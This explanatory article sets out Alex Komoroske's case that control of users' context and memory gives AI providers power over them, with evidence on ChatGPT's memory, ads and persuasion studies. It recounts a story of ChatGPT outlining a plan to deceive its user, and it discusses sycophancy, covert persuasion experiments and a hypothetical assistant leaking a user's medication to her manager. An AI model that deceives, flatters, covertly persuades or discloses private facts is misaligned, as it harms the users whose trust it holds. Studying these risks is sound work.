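# Alex Komoroske on context, memory and control of personal data in AI

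## Why Komoroske thinks context matters more than the model

Alex Komoroske is a technology executive and writer who argues that the information an AI system has about its user matters more than which model the system runs. He calls this information "context", the accumulated personal data, history and preferences that the system draws on when it answers that user. He thinks whoever holds a person's context gains power over that person. He has made this argument since 2025, as chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT came to store facts from old conversations and use them in new ones.

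Komoroske spent 13 years at Google and left as a director of product management, according to Every's *He's Building AI for the Person You Want to Become*. Nick Grossman, who interviewed him for the podcast *The Slow Hunch*, says he worked on products including Chrome's web platform, augmented reality and Search. He then headed corporate strategy at the payments company Stripe. He is now co-founder and chief executive of Common Tools, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose). Common Tools builds the kind of system he recommends, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. Most weeks he publishes *Bits and Bobs*, a long list of short notes, and announces it on a mailing list, komoroske-updates. Many of the notes are only a sentence or two long, and a reader has to piece his reasons together from several issues.

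### The June 2025 essay

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published an essay about a "gentle singularity", in which AI gradually transforms society for the better. Komoroske replied on 16 June with *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future*, published in Techdirt. He shares much of Altman's optimism but objects that Altman writes about research and leaves out who will distribute and control the technology. As Komoroske reads him, Altman assumes that a handful of central providers will run the transformation, with ChatGPT as the main gateway. Komoroske argues that a system that knew everyone intimately and steered society toward prosperity would amount to a dictator. Even if it were benevolent, it would have no way to correct its own errors and people would have no way to leave.

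The essay's thesis is that "whoever controls your context controls you." In a Bluesky post the same day, which BMann Consulting's *Article* reproduces, Komoroske wrote that AI could become universal infrastructure, like electricity, or turn out like social media, depending on "who owns your context."

Others shared his view. Two weeks earlier, *Context is all you need* (Tina He, jad and Fu, 2025) had ranked context above algorithms, computing power and data as the most valuable resource in AI. Komoroske and several other technologists later met to discuss both pieces. *The Context Wars* (Komoroske, Chitnis and colleagues, undated), an account of that meeting, describes a struggle over who owns the context that makes AI personal and treats the race to build the smartest model as secondary.

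Unlike people who want to decentralize everything, Komoroske accepts in the essay that central control of the models themselves may be inevitable, because they need so much capital and gain so much from scale. The danger, he writes, is bundling those models with central storage of people's contexts and memories, which ties each user to one provider. People could share the computing while each kept their own context. His case therefore depends on the claim that context can be separated from the model, which has a technical basis.

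### What a model receives when it answers

A large language model is a very large set of numbers that its developer fixes during training. A program sends the model text through a programming interface (an API) and gets text back. In Every's *Transcript* of a July 2025 interview, Komoroske calls the model "stateless", meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next. The company that runs the model may log the request, but the logged text affects the next answer only if somebody sends it to the model again.

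So the product around the model has to supply everything. When a person types a question into a chatbot, the product assembles a longer text that may include general instructions, earlier messages, some facts about the user and finally the question. Engineers call this text the context. Komoroske often uses the word more narrowly, for the part that concerns the user. Memory is a product feature that stores information from past conversations and feeds it into later ones. According to *Why I Turned Off ChatGPT's Memory* (Taylor, 2026), ChatGPT's version saves what the system rates as important about a user and can also draw on past chats.

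Getting the right material into that text takes work. Willison (2025), in *Context plumbing*, quotes the designer Matt Webb, who explains that context appears in scattered places as emails arrive and people edit documents. These places are often far from where the model runs, so somebody has to move the context there.

An invented example shows how much an answer can depend on context. A woman asks a chatbot how to train for a half-marathon in ten weeks. With no history, the model returns a standard plan of four runs a week, with a long run that gets longer each Sunday. Suppose the product then adds three facts from earlier conversations: she broke a bone in her foot in the spring, she has run no further than five kilometres since, and she works nights from Monday to Wednesday. The same model now returns advice to see her doctor before building up distance, run at the end of the week and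 consider a later race. A competitor's model given the same facts would probably return much the same advice. Even a far better model could not take her injury into account without them.

### From separate layers to lasting power

If the model keeps nothing about the user, the product can send the same text to another company's model. Komoroske says in the interview that he worries less about the model, as long as people can choose among several and none of them remembers anything about the user. He compares model makers to the firms that laid the internet's cables. Those firms spent heavily on capacity that was good for society, then had little power over prices because anyone could lay another cable alongside.

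Komoroske (2025), in *Bits and Bobs 11/24/25*, goes further and calls the models "practically commodity". He compares their makers to early electricity companies, which competed on quality and price until customers stopped caring whose electricity they used. The one flaw he sees in the comparison strengthens his case, because power lines, unlike APIs, form a natural monopoly. He also cites the Unix wars, when a few expensive operating systems shared a stable market until Linux, which was free, arrived.

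Context is harder to replace than a model because it builds up through use. In *On the O’Reilly Radar*, Davidson describes a user who has to start over when switching products because Claude has learned one set of preferences and ChatGPT holds the current projects. Taylor reports that many people tell him they cannot leave ChatGPT because it "knows them so well".

Finally, Komoroske states an "iron law" of software strategy, that whoever stores the important data has ten times the leverage of whoever does not. He adds a second law, that controlling what the user sees on the screen brings a similar advantage. A company that only sells access to a model through an API has neither advantage. He thinks this is why OpenAI is pushing so hard to own the whole consumer product, including the user's history.

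The tenfold figure is a strategist's rule of thumb, and Komoroske gives no measurement for it. The step before it in his argument is also weaker than it seems, because people do start over even though it takes effort. Each of Davidson's agents, for example, rebuilds from scratch the context the others already have. Starting over is harder when a good answer needs more history. The runner could retype her three facts in a minute, but someone with two years of medical questions, half-finished drafts and family troubles in one account would find it much harder, and might not remember what was there.

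### ChatGPT as AOL

Komoroske bases his forecast on the history of the internet. He calls ChatGPT "kind of the AOL of this era" in the interview, which is dated 9 July 2025 in the podcast's listing (AI and I, *Intentional Tech*, 2025). AOL brought much of America online in the 1990s. It was a partly closed service with its own chat rooms and keywords, but it also led its customers to the open web, which no company controlled and which eventually overwhelmed it. He expects chatbots to play a similar part, as the first obvious use of a technology whose larger uses will come later and from elsewhere.

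His interviewer, Dan Shipper, asked why the right parallel was not Microsoft, which taught the world to use personal computers, built the platform everyone else had to build on, and kept its position for decades. Komoroske answered that language models are like the internet, a general capability for which nobody has yet built the equivalent of the web. In his view, a closed product starts a new era because it packages the technology neatly. As the possible uses multiply, they outgrow what any one company can build, and an open system takes over if there is "any way for it to escape". He thinks APIs provide that escape for AI. OpenAI offered one before it released ChatGPT, and he thinks competitors would now find it very hard to close theirs.

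He immediately admitted that this might be only a hope, since open and closed systems have tended to alternate and closed ones have dominated for the past decade. The analogy also supports his main argument less than it seems to. AOL lost its customers to the open web, which they could use without bringing anything with them. If he is right that context accumulates and is hard to move, ChatGPT's users have a reason to stay that AOL's mostly lacked.

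By the following spring, he was using the comparison differently. In *Bits and Bobs 5/26/26*, Komoroske (2026) discusses software agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, and describes the industry as "still in the Mosaic era, awaiting the AOL". Mosaic was an early web browser. He thought that, at least for agents, the product that would bring in the general public had yet to appear.

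### Are the models really interchangeable?

The evidence from 2026 supports a weaker version of Komoroske's premise. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines a set of benchmarks into one Intelligence Index. It sometimes changes the tests, so scores can be compared only within one version. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 in June, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much for 5.7 percent more*, and 50 on the version that The Code reproduced in September.

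The gaps between the leading models close quickly. Fable 5 came out in June about five points ahead of any other company's best model. By mid-July, Artificial Analysis (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within one point of it and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, within three. In September, Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied at 53. A user who could switch between these models would have lost little by doing so. Users also had a practical reason to want that option, because on 16 June, within days of Fable 5's launch, Artificial Analysis noted that the model was not available for use.

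The differences are large further down the field. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65, in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, and Meta's Muse Wonder a score of 44, in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36...*, so those two models are not interchangeable commodities. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matter especially to Komoroske's argument because no provider can withdraw them. Sebastian Raschka ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first among them in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), and the best of them trail the strongest closed models by some months.

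Prices also don't quite fit the pattern of a commodity market. Komoroske wrote in November 2025 that no model provider had any pricing power. In July 2026 Fable 5 cost $2.75 per task on the index, against $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.94 for Kimi K3, which scored almost as well. Anthropic evidently believed that some customers would pay nearly three times as much for a small advantage. Komoroske also suggested in the same notes that progress might be close to levelling off, but the models released since then show that it was not.

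His more modest remark, that most uses do not need the extra quality, still holds. A long software project does need it, but a model several months old would handle the runner's question well. Komoroske's argument about power requires only that users can always find two or three good models from different companies, and through 2026 they have been able to.

The index cannot show whether context matters more than the model, because none of its ten parts measures how much an answer improves when the model has the user's history. The version in use in June gave the most weight to agents' professional work, programming and a simulated banking service, and less to science and general knowledge.

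### When context makes answers worse

Mike Taylor, who comes from internet marketing, has ChatGPT's memory turned off. With memory on, anything from an old chat may affect a new answer, and he cannot tell what did. He compares this to marketers checking a client's Google ranking, which they used to do in a private browser window because their own clicks had moved the client to the top of their results. Spotify similarly recommends him the soundtrack of a children's film because his daughter uses his account. ChatGPT once tried to make a feature of a basic website "as dope as possible" because of a Kanye West quotation in his settings, and it gave him advice on barbecue ribs that seemed to fit his Hoboken zip code. He calls the slow build-up of stale preferences, mistakes and contradictions "context rot". Engineers already used the phrase, as Chroma's *Lance Martin on the Current State of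 Agents* (2026) shows, and Taylor applies it to the memory of a consumer chatbot.

These are one man's anecdotes, and he allows that memory may be worth the loss of control for most people. But the runner's case shows how outdated context can distort a model's answers. If her foot healed a year ago and the injury is still in storage, she gets overly cautious advice and doesn't know why. More capacity does not fix this. Fowler (2026) writes in *Fragments*, reporting on a retreat of software developers, that models now accept much longer texts but do not necessarily attend to the right parts. One participant keeps the standing instructions for his agents under 200 lines.

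Komoroske (2025) writes in *Bits and Bobs 7/7/25* that the quality of the context largely determines the quality of the result, and that irrelevant items distract the model. He criticizes ChatGPT's memory, which he calls a dossier, because the user cannot open it and say "include this, not that". He proposes instead a drawer at the top of the conversation that shows everything the model will receive about the user. The system would suggest items, and the user could add or delete them. By May 2026 he was also describing how context decays within a single session, as an agent's working text becomes "increasingly polluted and corrupted" while the model stays the same.

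Taylor and Komoroske therefore agree more than the title of Taylor's essay suggests. Taylor also wants the model to have context, as long as he has chosen it and put it in the prompt himself. Both men prefer a small, well-kept selection of data to a large store of it, which complicates the claim that holding the most data gives a company power. If a good answer needs only a page of well-chosen facts, a rival can catch up with the company that holds ten years of chats sooner than Komoroske's iron law implies.

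User control doesn't settle the matter either. The Kanye quotation was in Taylor's custom instructions, the part of ChatGPT's context that users can read and change at any time.

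## What Komoroske expects to go wrong when one provider holds the context

### How data piles up in one place

Komoroske (2025), in *Bits and Bobs 4/28/25*, traces the concentration of personal data to an accident in the history of the web. The first browsers could only fetch and display documents, and a server sent the same page to everyone who asked for it. Then browsers gained cookies, small pieces of text that a site stores on a visitor's computer and gets back on the next visit. Browsers return each cookie only to the "origin" it came from, roughly a domain such as google.com. When JavaScript later allowed pages to run programs and store more data in the browser, the designers applied the same boundary to each new feature because that was easier than drawing another.

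Komoroske calls the resulting security model the same-origin paradigm, and apps follow it too. Each site or app can access only its own data. This makes it safe to click on an unfamiliar link, because the new site has no information about the visitor. But once the visitor types something in, the site's owner can do anything with it, including sending it to a third party. Users also have to move information between services themselves, usually by copying and pasting, because no service can access another's data.

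In the Every interview, Komoroske imagines a person choosing between a start-up's clever new scheduling tool and a similar feature in Google Calendar. Google already has the person's appointments. The start-up would need all of them, and the person cannot tell whether it will keep them safe or how it makes its money. So most people choose Google, which then receives their next year of appointments as well. He calls this pull "data gravity." A rule that protects people from thousands of unknown sites therefore leads them to give more of their data to a few very large companies.

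He adds that those companies build only a fraction of what the data would allow. Every company has what he calls a Coasian floor, after the economist Ronald Coase, which is the smallest audience that makes a new feature worth the effort. The floor rises as the company grows, because a mistake affects more users and more people have to agree on each decision. At Google, he says, a team told that a feature might bring in 50,000 new daily users would reply that it wouldn't build it even for 50 million. Only the owner of an origin can add features there, so a tool for 50,000 people with an unusual need never gets built.

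Data gravity is weaker than this account suggests. Komoroske himself remarks that many start-ups begin by asking for access to a user's Gmail, and that most early adopters don't mind. ChatGPT is a bigger exception. It launched in 2022 with no user data, while Google had a great deal, and ChatGPT now reaches 1.2 billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). A sufficiently new product overcame the pull of existing data. The theory better explains why OpenAI then started accumulating data of its own.

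### The "double agent"

In slides that share the title of his Techdirt essay, Komoroske describes the AI he fears as "Not your agent. A double agent." The phrase fits an assistant that helps its user but belongs to a company with something to sell.

Komoroske recalls in the interview that somebody at a large technology company promised a tool that would be "personal, proactive, powerful". He objected to "personal" because the company wanted to sell him ads. He would welcome a proactive and powerful assistant that worked only for him, but he finds those qualities "terrifying" when combined with a company's dossier on him.

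In his April 2025 notes, Komoroske compares a chatbot's lack of memory to a term limit, because a chatbot that starts every conversation afresh cannot develop long-term plans for anyone. With memory, he suggests, it might first flatter the user to sell a better subscription, then steer the user to the company's partners, and eventually suggest calling Congress about a regulation the company dislikes. He also repeats a second-hand story about a heavy user who asked ChatGPT how it would deceive her. It replied with a detailed plan that began with waiting until she was alone in a hotel room on a business trip. The story illustrates how useful a profile would be to a manipulator, but it doesn't show that a company has used one that way.

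In the Techdirt essay, Komoroske writes that people at OpenAI genuinely want to build something beneficial. He blames the incentives of an aggregator, not a plot by anyone. An aggregator is a company that gathers most of the users in a market, so that suppliers must go through it to reach them, and it earns more when people stay longer. He uses the chess term Zugzwang for a bad move that a player has to make. He says Facebook set out to connect friends and ended up chasing engagement because it had to compete with TikTok. When his interviewer asked what he would do in Altman's place, he said he would do the same as OpenAI, and that he saw systems like his own as a complement to ChatGPT.

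If Komoroske is right about incentives, the harms should appear as the provider's business grows, even if the company means every promise it makes. Changes to ChatGPT since 2025 allow a partial check of this prediction.

### What ChatGPT keeps about its users

Komoroske's first complaint is about the profile itself. "A dossier is not for you; it is about you," he writes in the essay. The programmer Simon Willison had used the word "dossier" in a post a few weeks earlier.

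*I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) examines the version of ChatGPT's memory that OpenAI launched on 10 April 2025. Until then, ChatGPT had kept a list of notes that Willison could read and delete. The new version also drew on all his past chats, apparently by keeping a running summary of them and inserting it into every new conversation. He first noticed the change when he asked for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume and got one with a sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the town where he lives.

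Willison then used a prompt that made ChatGPT print the summary. It covered his programming interests at length, along with his cooking and his fondness for pelicans, although ChatGPT was not the chatbot he used most. A section of technical data included his phone model, the age of his account in weeks and a rating of his last 121 messages, with 30 marked as good interactions and 9 as bad. Komoroske suggests in the interview that a bad rating might mean the user had tried to manipulate the chatbot, but the text Willison published does not define the label. Willison took some comfort from the contents, because the choice of details seemed sensible, but he objected to losing control over what went into his conversations. OpenAI met one of his requests that August, when it introduced memory confined to a single project.

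One man's profile cannot show what ChatGPT usually stores, but *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined data from 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States. These users had requested their data from OpenAI under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated it for research. The files contained 2,050 saved memories from 65 of the users. The researchers searched the messages that had triggered these memories for words such as "remember" and "store", and found a request in 84 cases, or 4 percent. They detected no request for the other 96 percent. The search would have missed requests in unusual words, so the share that ChatGPT saved without being asked may be somewhat lower.

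The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label the memories. It found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28 percent of them. It put 7 percent in the categories that the law protects most strictly, most often health. About a third of the participants had health information stored, although OpenAI's policy is not to store such details unless the user asks. The labels are rough, since GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators only 74 percent of the time on a sample of 100. It was much more reliable, at 93 percent, in identifying memories about a person's state of mind, which made up 52 percent of the total. One example in the paper describes a user's fear of failure in big career decisions.

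Dash and colleagues report that 84 percent of these memories were grounded directly in what users had written, judging by overlap in wording. A few were guesses, as when someone asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana.

The study supports Komoroske's point about who decides what goes into the profile. It is weaker evidence about secrecy, because it covered saved memories, which users can view and delete, but not the running summary that Willison had to use a trick to extract.

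OpenAI has since made that summary easier to see. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT’s memory works* describes a new system, which the company began offering to paying users in the United States in June 2026. It updates memories in the background and gives users a summary they can review. OpenAI also wants memories to stay current, so that a birthday party planned for next Saturday is remembered as a past event once the day has gone by. This would help the runner whose foot has healed. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the current help page, explains how to correct the summary, delete items, start a temporary chat that creates no memories, or turn memory off. ChatGPT may also list the old chats, files or emails that contributed to an answer.

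These controls are a serious answer to Komoroske's concerns. Memory saves people from repeating themselves, and those who dislike it don't have to use it. Users can also see more of their profile than they could in 2025, but still only part of it. OpenAI acknowledges that the summary may omit details and that the list of sources may not show everything that shaped an answer. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring up a subject less often but doesn't delete the information at its source. To remove a fact completely, a user may have to delete both the saved memory and the chat it came from. Memory can now also draw on stored files and connected apps such as Gmail.

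### The cost of leaving

A fuller profile makes it harder to switch providers, which Komoroske thinks OpenAI and its competitors intend. He also worries that people who want to stay could lose access. In his April 2025 notes, he mentions someone who was locked out of their OpenAI account and asks readers to imagine this happening if ChatGPT were "the operating system for your life".

Willison spent more of his time with Claude even though ChatGPT had a detailed profile of him, which suggests that leaving may be less difficult than Komoroske expects. Some of the context isn't exclusive to OpenAI, since a competitor can ask for access to the same Gmail account. The rest is harder to move, because tools for importing memories can transfer only what the first service reveals.

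### Flattery

Komoroske expects a company that depends on engagement to produce "sycophantic AI", which tells people what they want to hear. In his slides, he combines the word with "parasocial", which describes a fan's one-sided attachment to a celebrity, to make "sycosocial". Memory could make the problem worse, because a chatbot with a record of someone's hopes has more information about what that person wants to hear.

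Dash and colleagues show that ChatGPT keeps such a record. Of the memories about a person's state of mind, 73 percent contained a wish, preference or goal. One memory described a user who relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors. Flattery could harm that person. The researchers list sycophancy among the risks of chatbots, but they studied what ChatGPT stores, not how its answers change. A test of Komoroske's claim would have to give the same model the same mistaken opinion, with and without a user's profile, and compare how often it agreed. He cites no such test in the essay.

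OpenAI states in another help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, that it does not optimize for time spent. If this is true, it answers the charge about engagement, but following users' preferences can also lead to flattery. One of OpenAI's tests of good memory is whether ChatGPT follows a user's stated preferences. This helps a vegetarian who asks for recipes, but it is less helpful to somebody who has said they like encouragement and then presents a bad business plan.

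Subscription income doesn't remove the temptation either, because a flattered customer may be more likely to renew. Komoroske thinks users must pay for an AI system if it is to work for them, but he doesn't think payment is enough.

### Advertising

Komoroske predicted in April 2025 that some chatbot would eventually have paid placement in its results, and asked whether this would shatter people's trust. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August, ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year and had tens of thousands of advertisers.

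Memory does help to choose the ads. OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and earlier responses to ads, according to its launch announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The help page says ChatGPT may use memories to choose ads when both memory and ad personalization are on. Users can turn personalization off, so that ads are based only on the current conversation and basic details such as general location.

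The rules vary by region. OpenAI did not initially offer personalized ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *ChatGPT-Werbung* that OpenAI had included them in its EU privacy policy by late August, and that under this policy the ads require consent and can draw on earlier chats. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, also says users can choose whether to opt in before personalized ads begin.

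Komoroske was right that advertising would come and would use the dossier, but it has come in a milder form than he feared. The ads are labeled and appear below the answer, and OpenAI says that they run on separate systems and that advertisers cannot change ChatGPT's answers. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. OpenAI also keeps ads out of conversations about health and politics, although its help page leaves open whether a remembered health detail could influence an ad in a later conversation about something else. The company reported in March that its measures of trust showed no effect from the ads, but it gave no figures.

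OpenAI argues that ads pay for access for people who would not subscribe. People who object to ads can buy a more expensive plan or, where the option exists, stay on the free plan without ads and get fewer messages and features. Komoroske's argument about forced moves concerns what happens later, if competition makes it costly to keep ads and answers apart. Outsiders might not notice if the company started mixing them, because a sponsored sentence inside an answer would carry no label unless the company added one, and people with different profiles already get different answers to the same question.

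### Small nudges and open arguments

The hardest harm to detect would be a long series of "imperceptible nudges" toward behavior that benefits the company. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something close to this by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

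This is evidence against the idea that a chatbot can gradually change people's convictions without their noticing. Open persuasion by AI is much stronger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study of British political issues, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a written message from the same model, and more than a third of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

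Komoroske could still be right despite the covert experiment's result. The experiment compared hidden arguments with open ones, so it did not measure whether knowing a user well makes a chatbot more persuasive. The chatbot also had to wait for its topic to come up, and people may seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. It was arguing against opinions users already held, whereas a company may only need to sway a customer who is undecided between two similar phones. An average effect of one point could also matter to a provider with a very large audience, since among 100 million users it would amount to a million people.

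Still, knowing the user may matter less for persuasion than Komoroske assumes. He reasons that a language model that knows someone can work out the best way to convince them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and found that AI was more persuasive than world championship debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a charity. They attribute the advantage to how quickly AI produces large amounts of information. When they held it to human speed and human-length messages, experts who had received coaching could match it. A provider would have the same advantage even if it held no personal data about the user.

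Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that earlier survey experiments probably overstated the danger chatbots pose to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Shopping may be different, because a person who asks ChatGPT which phone to buy has already started the conversation and wants to hear a case for one phone.

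## The theory of privacy he relies on: contextual integrity

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who introduced it to legal scholars in a 2004 article and expanded it in her 2010 book *Privacy in Context*. In this theory, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting where someone shared it. The idea suits Komoroske's argument because a chatbot's dossier on a user consists largely of things the user typed in willingly, which would no longer be private if privacy meant only secrecy.

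Diamantis recounts in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that American law often treated anything a person had ever made available to a third party as public, and that companies could do almost anything with public data. Nissenbaum wanted to explain why people still have a claim to privacy over information they have shared.

### The five parameters

Nissenbaum (2019) writes in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* that a privacy norm refers to five features of an information flow: the subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes, for example in confidence or because a law requires it.

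Suppose the runner from the earlier example asks an AI assistant whether she can safely train while taking an antidepressant, and the assistant remembers that she takes one. A month later she asks it to write to her manager about swapping a Tuesday night shift. It sends a message explaining that she has slept badly since she started the antidepressant.

| Parameter | Question to the assistant | Message to the manager |
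|---|---|---|
| Subject | The runner | The runner |
| Sender | The runner | The assistant, writing in her name |
| Recipient | The assistant and the company that runs it | Her manager |
| Type of information | Her medication | Her medication |
| Transmission principle | For an answer to a health question | To arrange a shift swap, without her choosing to mention it |

The subject and the type of information are the same in both columns, so a rule that sorts facts into private and public cannot be used to distinguish the two flows. The other three parameters differ. In most workplaces, an employee who wants to swap a shift doesn't have to explain her medical history, so the message breaks a norm.

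Nissenbaum does not condemn every flow that breaks a norm, since some new practices are better than the old ones. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, describe three levels at which an analyst examines such a flow, looking at who gains and who loses, how it affects values such as fairness and democracy, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting. The runner's message does badly on all three. Her manager learns something that could count against her, she gains nothing she could not have got with a plain request, and people who fear such messages will be less frank when they need advice about their health. The same fact could properly go to the same manager if the runner were asking to stop working nights on medical grounds.

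Real users reason in similar ways. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), Taheri, Carrington and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell AI assistants. The participants judged the same disclosure differently depending on whether they saw the recipient as a nonjudgmental listener or as a company that holds data. They liked not having to repeat themselves, but information about their disabilities also turned up where it did not belong. One assistant kept inserting a fact about the interviewer's typing speed into unrelated emails. Taheri and colleagues conclude that memory changes the transmission principle, because what a user said for one task becomes available for every later one.

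### Komoroske's version

In the Every interview, Komoroske calls contextual integrity the "gold standard" of what people mean by privacy. He says lawyers look instead for consent and are satisfied once the user has accepted the terms, while engineers look for end-to-end encryption, which makes a message unreadable to everyone except its sender and recipient. Neither would have helped the runner. She had probably accepted terms that let the assistant use her past chats, and her manager could have received the message over an encrypted connection.

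Komoroske says people want a service to use their data in ways they understand, in their interest and without surprises. On one slide, he makes the point that your therapist and your coworker cannot be the same person. An assistant that listens to someone's troubles at night and drafts their work emails in the morning fills both roles with a single memory. He hopes to enforce the right boundaries in software, through a design he calls contextual flow control.

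His version moves the standard from society to the individual. American doctors, for example, must report certain diseases to the health authorities. A patient may not expect or want this, but Shvartzshnaider and Duddu cite such reporting as a flow that Nissenbaum's theory can accept, because it serves the public health that medicine exists to protect. Under Komoroske's wording, the report would violate that patient's privacy.

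### The Resonant Computing Manifesto

Contextual integrity also appears in the Resonant Computing Manifesto, a statement of five principles for software in the age of AI. Komoroske organized the group that wrote it, according to Techdirt's *Bring Back Innovation That Empowers, Rather Than Extracts*. The group included Simon Willison and the article's author, Mike Masnick. The principles are that software should be private, dedicated to its user, plural (so that no single company controls people's digital spaces), adaptable and prosocial.

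Komoroske sent an earlier version of *The Resonant Computing Manifesto* (2025) to a mailing list on 22 October 2025. Under "Private", it required that users "stay in full control of their data and context", and it did not mention contextual integrity. In the version on the manifesto's website, updated on 18 November, the drafters call people "primary stewards of their own context" and acknowledge that data "often involves multiple stakeholders". They add contextual integrity under "Dedicated" and explain it as data use that "aligns with your expectations".

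The later text drops the phrase "full control" but keeps the idea of control, since the stewards still determine how their context is used. When Masnick announced the manifesto's public launch in Techdirt, he quoted the new wording and then explained the privacy principle as "systems where you control your own data".

### Norms and ownership

In her book, Nissenbaum calls privacy a right to the appropriate flow of personal information rather than a right to control information about oneself. Control is one possible transmission principle in her theory, as when a doctor may pass on a record only with the patient's permission, but other settings have other rules. Komoroske asks for both contextual integrity and ownership. In the Every interview, he says his data should be "only for me to see" and that he should choose who else sees it.

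When the information concerns only the user, the two demands rarely conflict. Both are reasons against sending the message to the runner's manager, and against a company reusing old conversations for purposes the user would not have expected.

They differ when the information is about somebody else, and an inbox contains many other people's secrets. Suppose a friend tells the runner by email, in confidence, that she is leaving her husband. The runner connects her email to an AI system that works only for her and that no company can look into. She then asks it to invite the friend and some other people to dinner, and to tell them how the other guests have been. If it mentions the separation to the others, it has followed its owner's instructions and used only her data. But the information is about the friend, who shared it in confidence, so by Nissenbaum's standard the invitation violates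 her privacy, regardless of who owns the inbox.

The friend had no standing under the October wording, but under the November wording she has a stake, and a steward normally has duties that an owner lacks. The principle still doesn't settle what should happen when the steward and another stakeholder disagree. If the system refused to pass on the friend's secret, it would violate the manifesto's requirement that it work "exclusively for you".

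Komoroske could reply that people have always held their friends' secrets, and that the user is responsible for keeping them, whatever software she uses. This is a good answer if the runner reads each invitation before it goes out, but a weaker one if an agent sends dozens of messages without her supervision, because then nobody who knows the friend's wishes has considered them.

### Two criticisms

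Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accuse language-model researchers of "CI-washing", or borrowing the theory's vocabulary without its substance. They consider four claims essential: that privacy is appropriate flow, that norms determine what is appropriate, that a flow has all five parameters, and that analysts must examine whether the norms are legitimate. Of the nine studies they checked, seven used the five parameters properly, but only one treated privacy as appropriate flow, and none satisfied the claims about norms and their legitimacy. The researchers had mostly used laws or survey answers in place of norms, but a law can permit something that people rightly resent, such as photographing a stranger on a train, and a survey records what individuals prefer.

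Shvartzshnaider and Duddu did not examine the manifesto, but the same objection could be raised against it. "Aligns with your expectations" describes one person's preferences and leaves out whether those expectations are fair to anyone else. They accept that parts of the theory can be useful on their own, as long as people who use them don't claim to have protected privacy in Nissenbaum's sense.

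Diamantis objects to the theory itself, or at least to its use in court. He imagines a neutral judge applying it in a dispute between a company and a customer. The judge must first decide what the setting is. Supporters of the theory compare Google's search engine to a public library, which keeps its readers' records confidential. Google could reply that its users are customers, or accept the comparison and point out that libraries ask for identification before they lend a book. The judge must then weigh values such as freedom, security and efficiency with no ranking among them. Diamantis expects the side with more money and better lawyers to win most such arguments.

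He also expects the losses to last. A company that loses in court can change its practice slightly and try again. If it wins, people get used to the practice, which then becomes part of the norms that the next judge consults. A company can also shift the norms without going to court, by changing its practices too slowly for anyone to notice.

Nissenbaum concedes, in passages Diamantis quotes from her book, that the theory seems to offer no buffer against gradual change, and she hopes that well-established social settings will resist it. Diamantis does not consider this an answer. He also reports that when he surveyed papers by her and her frequent co-authors in September 2025, they had not meaningfully addressed earlier critics. But he admits that every rival theory may be worse.

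He considers a repair that gives priority to the point of view of one party, such as the consumer. Komoroske's version already does this, so it avoids the dispute over whether a search engine is a library or a shop. It offers less protection against slow change. Once people are used to an assistant that remembers everything, its use of their memories no longer surprises them. Komoroske would then have to rely on the other half of his definition, that the use must be in their interest.

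### Can AI systems follow such norms?

Even a company that doesn't want to exploit its users needs a model that leaves inappropriate information out of messages. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested models on this using ten fictional people, each with about 147 stored facts covering health, money, work, relationships and other matters. The models received all of a person's facts and had to write messages for about 46 tasks, such as applying to a bank for a loan. The same fact could be necessary in one message and inappropriate in another.

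A second model checked which facts each message revealed. The main measure, the violation rate, is the share of facts that a model should have withheld but revealed at least once in five attempts at each task. If a model has a probability *p* of revealing a fact on each attempt, its chance of revealing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so a 5 percent risk on each attempt becomes 23 percent over five attempts.

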